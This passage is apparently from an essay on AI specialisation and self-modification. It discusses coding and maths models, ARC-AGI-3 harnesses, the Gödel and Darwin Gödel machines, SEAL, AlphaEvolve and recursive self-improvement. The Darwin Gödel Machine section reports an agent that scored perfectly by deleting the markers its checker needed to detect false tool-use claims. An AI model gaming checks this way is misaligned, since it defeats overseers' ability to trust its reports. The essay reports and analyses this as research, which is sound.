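The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 was trained with far more computing power than o1. Nobody knows how well o1-ioi would have done if OpenAI had used as much computing power to specialise it further. Contest programming also suits this kind of training unusually well, since a computer can mark every attempt.

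Researchers also still use hand-written strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. With it, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with publicly available weights to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) specialises the whole process, from the choice of training problems to a procedure for repeatedly improving answers, and tests the resulting models on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads. Specialisation seems to let weaker or cheaper models reach a level that the largest general models reach without it.

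The leading systems for long software projects, which matter more to software companies than contests do, are also general models. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* reports comparisons that Google published when it announced Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, and Argon scored 55.0%. Argon led on a test of office knowledge work, with 68.9% to Astra's 63.1%. No outside body has checked Google's figures. If they are accurate, general models have different strengths even though neither company sells its model as a specialist.

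### From formal proofs to ordinary language

AI systems for Olympiad mathematics changed in a similar way within a year. Google DeepMind used two specialised systems on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems, and AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

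In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in English and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model, whose answers former medallists had marked.

The 2025 systems can be called general only with some qualification, because Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general tips on olympiad problems to its instructions. Aristotle, a specialised system built by the company Harmonic, did equally well that year, solving five problems in Lean. Its approach has an advantage, because a computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct, while a proof in English needs a careful reader.

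General models have since begun to do research. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had gone unsolved for decades. The conjecture is that in any network that stays in one piece when any single line is removed, one can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. According to OpenAI, the same model has also completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, a task so different that no one would design a single module for both.

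### A sense for code that nobody designed

Yudkowsky proposed a codic cortex, a system designed for perceiving code. Language models now write working software without one, which is strong evidence that a machine does not need such a part to program well. Whether it would still help is unknown, because nobody has added a well-designed codic cortex to a modern model and measured the difference.

The models also needed far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 238 words a minute, eight hours a day, would get through about two billion words in 50 years. The largest version of StarCoder 2, an open model for code released in 2024, trained on more than four trillion words and word fragments, counting repeats, which is well over a thousand times as much. A suitable built-in circuit might reduce the amount of training data needed, as the built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels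 did for images.

Training may also have produced something like a codic cortex on its own. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a separate network to break down the activations of one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, into "features", patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. One feature responded to mistakes in several programming languages, including a misspelling, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model reported an error in a program that had none. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, even when a function only called a second function that did the adding.

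That second example is close to what Sotala wanted from a code module, which was to recognise what a program does however it is written. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard found something related in a small transformer that they trained only to predict the next piece of text in programs that move a robot around a grid. As training went on, they could read the robot's position partway through a program more and more accurately from the network's activations, though the program's text did not state it. The model had learned to keep track of a program's intermediate state, as a person following the Fibonacci program also has to.

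But this learned sense for code was still patchy in early 2025, when Anjiang Wei and colleagues asked language models whether pairs of programs always gave the same results. In the two hardest categories, the best models' accuracy was about 64% and 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models often seemed to judge by how similar the programs looked. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are more useful as a warning that fluent code can hide gaps in understanding than as a measure of current ability.

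Whether the learned features amount to a codic cortex depends on how separate one expects such a cortex to be from the rest of the network. The features do some of the work a codic cortex would do, and some respond only to code. But they aren't a distinct part of the network, as the visual cortex is in the brain. Templeton and colleagues found them in the same layer as features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for flattery. Barrett and Kurzban's loose definition doesn't require a module to have its own location, so by that definition the model has a code module of sorts, which it acquired through the same training that taught it everything else.

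### Specialised parts that appear in training

To test more directly whether a general network develops specialised parts, researchers have also removed some of its units and checked which abilities suffered. Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues did this with image recognition in 2022. They trained one network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects, and a third to do both. The first two networks each did poorly on the other's task, so the two tasks evidently need different features. The third network did both tasks about as well as the networks trained on only one.

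The network did this by developing separate sets of units for faces and objects, though its early layers largely served both. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition badly and object recognition much less. Removing the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The researchers had not instructed the network to separate the tasks. Dobs and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, with other categories of image.

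Training to recognise both faces and objects was enough to produce separate circuits for each. This suggests that specialised circuits are useful, as supporters of premise 1 believe, and that neither evolution nor an engineer has to supply them.

In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched 18 language models for a counterpart of the brain's language network. Using a method from neuroscience, they identified the units that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Removing a small fraction of a model's units chosen this way badly damaged its performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units did not. They found units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts in only some of the models, so training does not reliably produce the same set of modules.

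Some models are built with separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight for each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues treat such models as evidence that broad ability depends on internal specialisation.

The name "expert" is misleading, though. In 2024 the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model and found no clear division of labour by subject. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts, while the router often sent particular words, or the indentation in code, to the same experts each time. Some experts in another model, OLMoE, did favour code or scientific papers, so the result varies with the design. Experts are also useful to engineers regardless of subject, because they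 let a model store a great many weights and use only some of them for each word.

Removing experts can have effects that we wouldn't predict if the experts were divided by subject. In 2025 Zunhai Su and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it began to produce repetitive and uninformative text. The whole model evidently relied on those three, much as the body relies on the heart in Yudkowsky's comparison of the mind with the body.

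### What specialisation is still good for

Goldfeder and colleagues make the strongest case that AI should specialise anyway. They extend their point about limited resources to animals and companies: a generalist animal or company may survive in many settings without being the best in any.

Tasks can also interfere with each other during training. Suppose two tasks share a weight. The slope of the error is −2 for the first task, so raising the weight would reduce the error, and 3 for the second, so lowering it would. Training on both adds the slopes to get 1 and lowers the weight, which makes the network slightly worse at the first task. Researchers call this drop in performance negative transfer.

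Alexis Conneau and colleagues saw this in 2019 when they trained a single model on up to 100 languages. Adding languages at first improved results for those with little training text, but beyond a certain number the model got worse at most languages. The decline was smaller in a larger model. Interference therefore does reduce performance, but partly because the model is too small. The network that Dobs and colleagues trained on faces and objects avoided most of it by dividing its units between the two tasks.

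Protein structure prediction is the best example in favour of specialisation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. Its designers included steps that help the network keep the distances between blocks geometrically consistent. For example, if block A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can be at most 10 units apart. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match one specialised for proteins, unless it developed specialised parts inside.

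They also accept the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the domain. They see no conflict, because a system can need less built-in knowledge of proteins and still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, supports their view. Its designers replaced some of the earlier version's protein-specific machinery with a more generic method related to the one used in image generators, but the system still only predicts the structures of molecules.

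Game programs also show that a general learning method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with no human strategy built in. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, then a leading chess program with a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games, with the rest drawn. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

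Whether a specialised part is designed by hand or trained matters more to Yudkowsky's argument than whether a system is general or specialised. Designing a codic cortex requires knowing what to look for in code, and that kind of knowledge has tended to become less useful as computing power grows. Training a copy of a general network only on code requires much less of it, so this might be a better way for an AI to specialise.

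A narrow focus can reduce the size of an AI system and the computation it needs. In the early ARC puzzles, a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer designed around the two-dimensional layout of these grids. It has 75 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and training it and running the test took a little over four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first version of the test, but only about 17% in the harder second version. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, a network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau with about 7 million weights scored about 45% on the first version and about 8% on the second.

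Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules with the help of built-in pattern detectors, and it solved about 13% of the public puzzles in the second version for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the general model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap on the second version is too large to be explained by that difference. The specialised programs cost far less to run but did much worse on the harder puzzles.

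### Learning unfamiliar games

Puzzles of a known type are a limited test of generality, because designers can prepare AI systems for them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made up of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

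The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. A system's score for a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%.

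The clearest example of a specialised part that helps greatly, but only within its domain, is software hand-built around a model for games the designers knew. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one of these games and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system with as much human knowledge as possible built into its surrounding software, which scored 95.3% on the public demonstration games.

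General models then improved quickly. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored well above that in September. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

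| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference between the columns comes from memory. Neither harness gives the model any information about the games, and both sets of results date from the same day, so the increase from 62.7% to 99.9% does not reflect progress over time. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the situation of human players, who remember their reasoning between moves.

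OpenAI had complained about this in July, when ARC Prize gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8%. The company reported 38.3% in its own tests, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. A better memory is acceptable by that standard because it would help with almost anything. It would help people just as broadly, and their small working memory may hold them back at programming more than any missing circuit does.

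It is unclear how unfamiliar the games still are, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks these results fit training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show whether Anthropic did this. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

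How Astra played may be more informative than its score. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. This looks like a small instance of the reprogramming that Yudkowsky described on the podcast, but Astra did it with notes and reasoning, much as a person does with pencil and paper, without changing its weights or architecture.

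## How existing AI systems modify themselves

The shorthand that Astra invented for the ARC games was only text in its context, the material a model can read while it works. Other AI systems have rewritten the software around a model, written training data that changed its weights, or sped up the training of later models. These changes differ in how long they last and in whether they could give an AI a new specialisation.

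| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts | Can it create a new specialisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | Notes on the rules of a game | As long as the model can still read the text | Only a temporary method |
| Scaffold and tools | A better program for editing files | Until something replaces it | Yes, as ordinary software outside the network |
| Weights | Further training on text the model wrote | Until later training overwrites it | Yes, much as practice does in a person |
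| Architecture | Extra layers, or new connections between units | For the life of the network | Yes, though the new parts still have to learn from data |
| Training code of a successor | A different rule for adjusting weights | In every model that the code trains | Yes, and it could affect everything the successor learns |

A system that redesigned its own architecture or training code would most strongly support premise 4, because people can already make changes similar to the others.

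### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. He called it a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous proof relies on a statement that refers to itself. One part of the program works on whatever problems it faces. Another part searches for proofs about the program's own code, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and what counts as success. The program makes a change only after proving that

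expected reward from making the change now > expected reward from keeping the current code and searching further

Suppose the machine earns 1 point an hour and has 100 hours left. A rewrite would take two hours to install and raise its earnings to 1.1 points an hour, so it would earn 98 × 1.1 = 107.8 points in total. That is more than the 100 points it would earn without the rewrite, but the machine must also prove that it would not earn more by waiting for a better one.

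If the axioms are correct, this condition rules out changes that look attractive but do harm later. In practice it also rules out nearly every useful change, because the machine would have to prove how the new code will perform on problems it has not yet seen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses a coding system in another. Nobody knows how to derive from axioms what a network with billions of weights will do with a new tool.

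According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea until powerful language models arrived, and newer systems accept test results in place of proof. Test results are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they provide direct evidence only about the tasks tested.

### A coding agent that edits its own software

Zhang and colleagues built their Darwin Gödel Machine around a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running programs. The agent's software is itself a program, so they reasoned that an agent that improved at programming would also improve at modifying itself. The first agent had only two crude tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The language model was frozen, meaning its weights never changed.

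The machine keeps an archive of working agents and repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from the archive.
2. It gives OpenAI's model o1 the record of a task on which that agent failed, and asks for one general improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into a copy of its own software.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and goes on to more if it can still edit code.
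5. The new agent joins the archive if it works.

An agent's chance of being the parent in step 1 is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no offspring gets about 0.047, almost half as much. Giving weaker agents a chance helps because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to higher scores later. On one benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

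The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt. If a proposed repair changed only test files, a new check made the agent try again.

Zhang and colleagues measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, which contains real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with three restricted versions.

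| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a control run, the starting agent wrote every modification, so the agents improved but could not use their improvements to modify themselves. SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for about 11 points. Its share may be smaller, because the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the control cost about $10,000. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent designed by humans, had already done as well as the full system, solving 51.0% of the same tasks.

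Part of the Polyglot gain came from luck in selecting the best agent. That agent solved 38.0% of the tasks the machine used to select it, but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent's score was about the same on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%.

The improvements carried over to other programming tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, and the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. The improvements carried over less consistently to other language models. On SWE-bench, the improved software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, and chance could easily explain differences that small.

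These figures also allow a rough comparison between redesigning an agent's software and giving it a better model. On Polyglot, 80 rounds of self-modification raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the original software. The redesign mattered more on SWE-bench. With the original tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did far better with the new ones.

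Nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code properly, and the machine discarded them. The damage was never permanent, because the model's weights stayed the same and the archive still held the older agents. The main experiments tested only programming, so they don't show whether the agents got worse at anything else.

A side experiment showed a weakness of relying on tests. Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program needed to detect such claims.

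Later systems can change more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive, and the agents could not change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and attributes gains in several domains to this approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which creates and improves tools while working on a task. All of these systems change the software around a language model but not the model itself.

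### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that does change a language model's weights. SEAL gives the model a short passage and prompts it to list statements that follow from the text. For example, given a sentence about a bridge that opened in 1932, the model might write that nobody could have crossed the bridge in 1930. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit the passage and the statements. Afterwards, the model has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

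Zweiger and colleagues call the list of statements a self-edit. A second loop teaches the model to write better ones:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The training program tries each self-edit three times on a copy of the model and measures how well the copy answers questions.
3. For each passage, the program keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers.
4. The program trains the model to write more self-edits like those 50.

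After two rounds of this, Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL with simpler ways of teaching the same facts to the same model, which had about 7 billion weights. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and its own statements, before learning to write self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
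| Passages and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and its own statements, after learning to write self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on a passage alone barely improved the model's answers, but training on its own restatements of the content helped a great deal. Learning to write self-edits added 7.3 points when the model was trained on one passage at a time, but only 2.8 points when it was trained on 200 together. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's statements were more useful than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With single passages, the advantage was only about seven questions out of 974, so it may be due to chance. The 4.4-point advantage with 200 passages is more convincing.

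They also tested SEAL on early ARC puzzles, using a smaller model. Each self-edit was a choice from a fixed set of training settings and ways to vary the examples, such as rotating the grids. The model succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and 0% without any change to its weights. But the test had only eight puzzles, picked because the model could solve them with well-chosen settings, and a single configuration designed by people solved all eight.

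SEAL's gains depend on having a test for whatever the model is learning. Every passage came with questions and answers that people had written. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program must retrain the model and then question it. One round needed 750 of these trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors. The skill of writing self-edits carried over to new passages, and from single passages to large batches, but these were all tests of reading and remembering facts.

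### Forgetting after weight updates

Changing a model's weights can damage what it already knows. Training on new text alters weights that also store other knowledge, and nothing moves them back towards values that suited earlier material unless the training data includes some of that material. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Zweiger and colleagues tested whether SEAL forgets what it has learned by giving it a series of passages and updating its weights after each one. As the updates accumulated, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages, but it did not forget them completely. The researchers did not measure whether it also got worse at unrelated skills such as arithmetic.

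The training method affects how much a model forgets. SEAL used a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained this way on code or mathematics kept more of their other abilities than models trained by changing all their weights, but usually learned less of the new subject. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported that training by reward caused less forgetting than training on examples, even when both taught the new task equally well.

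Forgetting also matters for premise 5. A person who learns to juggle does not forget how to read, but an AI that lost an old skill whenever it built a new module might never become more general. An AI could avoid forgetting by keeping separate copies of itself for separate tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps old agents. It would then need a way to choose between the copies, and no single copy would have all the skills.

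*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit broadly, as any procedure by which a system tries to improve its future performance, whether by changing its weights, its scaffold or the way it answers questions. But both SEAL and the follow-up let the model choose only its training data and some settings, which a fixed training method then applies. The model, like a person, can choose what to study but cannot redesign how it learns.

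### A search for better algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs instead of itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a person first supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve then gives some of its earlier programs and their scores to two Gemini 2.0 models, which suggest edits. The evaluator scores the edited programs, and AlphaEvolve stores them in a database and repeats the process.

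AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels reduces 64 to 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for matrices of complex numbers. Programs can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices, so the saving grows with size.

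AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. When Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system, such as the evolutionary search, results got worse each time. Stronger language models gave better results.

The models inside AlphaEvolve did not change, so they lost no earlier abilities, but the system did speed up the training of their successors. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made one frequently repeated calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling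 method that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Changes of this kind alter the training code, which is the deepest level of self-modification, but they don't change what a model can learn. A faster program for the same calculation makes training cheaper without giving the new model any specialisation that the old one lacked.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to premise 4 in its mathematical work. For many problems it developed a series of search programs. Early ones made rapid progress from a poor starting point, and later ones refined a nearly perfect solution. AlphaEvolve thus created specialised tools as a problem required them, although the tools were separate programs and not circuits in its network. Each program suits its own problem, but the method of finding them is very widely useful. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025)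 mentions later work in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well a program can approximate the shortest route through a set of cities.

The method works only where a program can score the answers, and writing a good scoring program is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People were still doing a large part of the design work, because they decided what counted as an improvement.

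Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's own models. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues also changed the model's weights during the search, by continuing to train an open model while it worked on a single problem. They reported a better result than AlphaEvolve's on a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers. This is the closest any system has come to adapting its own network to an unfamiliar task, but people wrote the training method, and they designed it to find one excellent solution rather than to teach the model a skill it could use elsewhere.

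### Pope's list of methods

In 2023, Pope listed 11 methods and found most of them disappointing. He made an exception for the last, which combines reinforcement learning with training data that a model rewrites. Anthropic was already using this combination to align its models. Newer results affect some of the other methods more than others.

| Method on Pope's list | What has changed since 2023 |
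|---|---|
| Language models rewrite their own training data | SEAL's model learned more from its own statements than from the original text |
| Language models set their own programming practice | In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a model on coding problems it had invented, and it improved at both coding and mathematics |
| Program search for more efficient training methods | AlphaEvolve made training faster but did not replace gradient descent |
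| Corrections to gradient descent that account for how its slope changes | Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a related method that people designed |
| Networks that learn to train other networks | Research continues, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* uses language models to design such learners |
| Simulated evolution of architectures | The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved an agent's software, but not its network |
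| Networks edit their own weights directly | Little, since SEAL's model chooses training data and leaves the edits to gradient descent |

The remaining entries cover training networks to learn faster, copying the learning rules of biological neurons, and building small learners into a network's layers. SEAL is an example of the first, because its outer loop teaches the model how to learn from a passage. The three systems provide no evidence about the other two entries.

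Pope's verdict now looks too pessimistic about methods in which a language model writes data, exercises or code. These methods need a model that is already capable, which supports the commenters who told him that an idea can fail at one scale and succeed at another. His broader view has held up better, because the successful methods supply better material or faster programs to the same kind of training rather than replacing it with a new way of learning.

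### How far premise 4 has been demonstrated

AI systems can build specialised software for themselves, test it and keep what works. This demonstrates premise 4 if a module can be an ordinary program in the scaffold. The evidence for modules in the weights is much weaker, because SEAL taught a model facts and training choices, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues adapted a model to one problem at a time. None of these systems found that it lacked a circuit for some domain, designed a new part of its network to supply one, and outperformed an identical system that used the same computing power for ordinary training.

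Cost may partly explain the lack of such a demonstration. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, so they could afford to try dozens of agents and discard many. They say the machine could in principle also rewrite its own training code, but they left this for future work because training a new model takes so much computing power. If each attempt required a $1 million training run, 80 attempts would cost $80 million before any testing.

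An AI could try its ideas on small networks first, as human researchers do, but a design that helps a small network does not always help a large one. It could also save money by predicting which changes were worth trying. To do this, it would need to understand its own design in the way Yudkowsky and Sotala assumed a self-modifying AI would, but the systems built so far have relied mainly on trial and error.

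## Whether self-improvement spreads and compounds

Premise 5 claims that an AI able to edit its own software would become much more general than people. For that to happen, its improvements have to spread, so that getting better at designing AI also makes it better at medicine, law and everything else. Supporters of the argument usually expect improvements to compound as well, with each one bringing the next sooner. Neither guarantees the other. An AI might double the speed of its own training code every month and learn nothing about medicine, or it might make one redesign that improves it in every domain and then be unable to make another.

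Compounding is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that some apply it whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for improvement without human involvement, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

### Better learning or more knowledge

Yudkowsky argued that skill at learning and self-improvement improves all other skills, whereas a better brain circuit for chess helps only with chess. As evidence, he usually cited human versatility, since a limited set of changes to the ancestral brain made farming, shipbuilding and chemistry all possible.

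The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008. Hanson thought that a capable mind's ability comes mostly from its content (a huge stock of particular facts, methods and habits) and much less from its overall design. For example, a medical student with an excellent memory still needs years to learn what hundreds of diseases look like. In 2011 he mocked the idea of a general power to improve by imagining a grand theory of "betterness". People get better at many things, but nobody expects someone to discover what betterness is and then improve at all of them at once. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was likewise a name for a large collection of separate abilities.

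If Hanson is right, an AI that redesigned its learning process would still have to gather most of its content, much of which belongs to other people and companies. He therefore expected many small improvements to come from many places and spread through trade and copying, and he doubted that one system could get far ahead of the rest.

Language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One learning process can master text, images and code, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it needs trillions of words that people wrote, as Hanson would expect. Research on training methods is equally hard to interpret. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year. This could reflect steady improvement in learning itself, but they also cite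 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress came from better training data, which is closer to the content that Hanson emphasises.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a person's intelligence depends on her body, her upbringing and the civilisation around her as well as her brain, so a gifted child who grew up alone in a jungle would invent very little. He thought most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, and that improving one brain would therefore soon stop helping unless its surroundings improved too.

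Surroundings clearly matter, but so does the brain. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee alongside their baby son, and she never learned to speak. An AI is also much better placed than the child in the jungle, because it can read most of what people have published and use many of their tools. Chollet's limit applies mainly to what nobody has written down, including the results of experiments nobody has done.

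### Fast and slow feedback

How far an improvement spreads therefore depends, as building a module does, on how quickly an AI can find out whether it is right.

| Task | How to check the result | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | Run it and time it | Seconds to hours |
| Proving a theorem in formal language | Run a proof-checking program | Seconds to minutes |
| Improving how large models learn | Train a large model and test it | Weeks to months |
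| Treating a slow disease | Run a clinical trial | Years |
| Changing what schools teach | Follow the pupils into adult life | Decades |

Parts of AI research are near the top of this table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model has to make a small training program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

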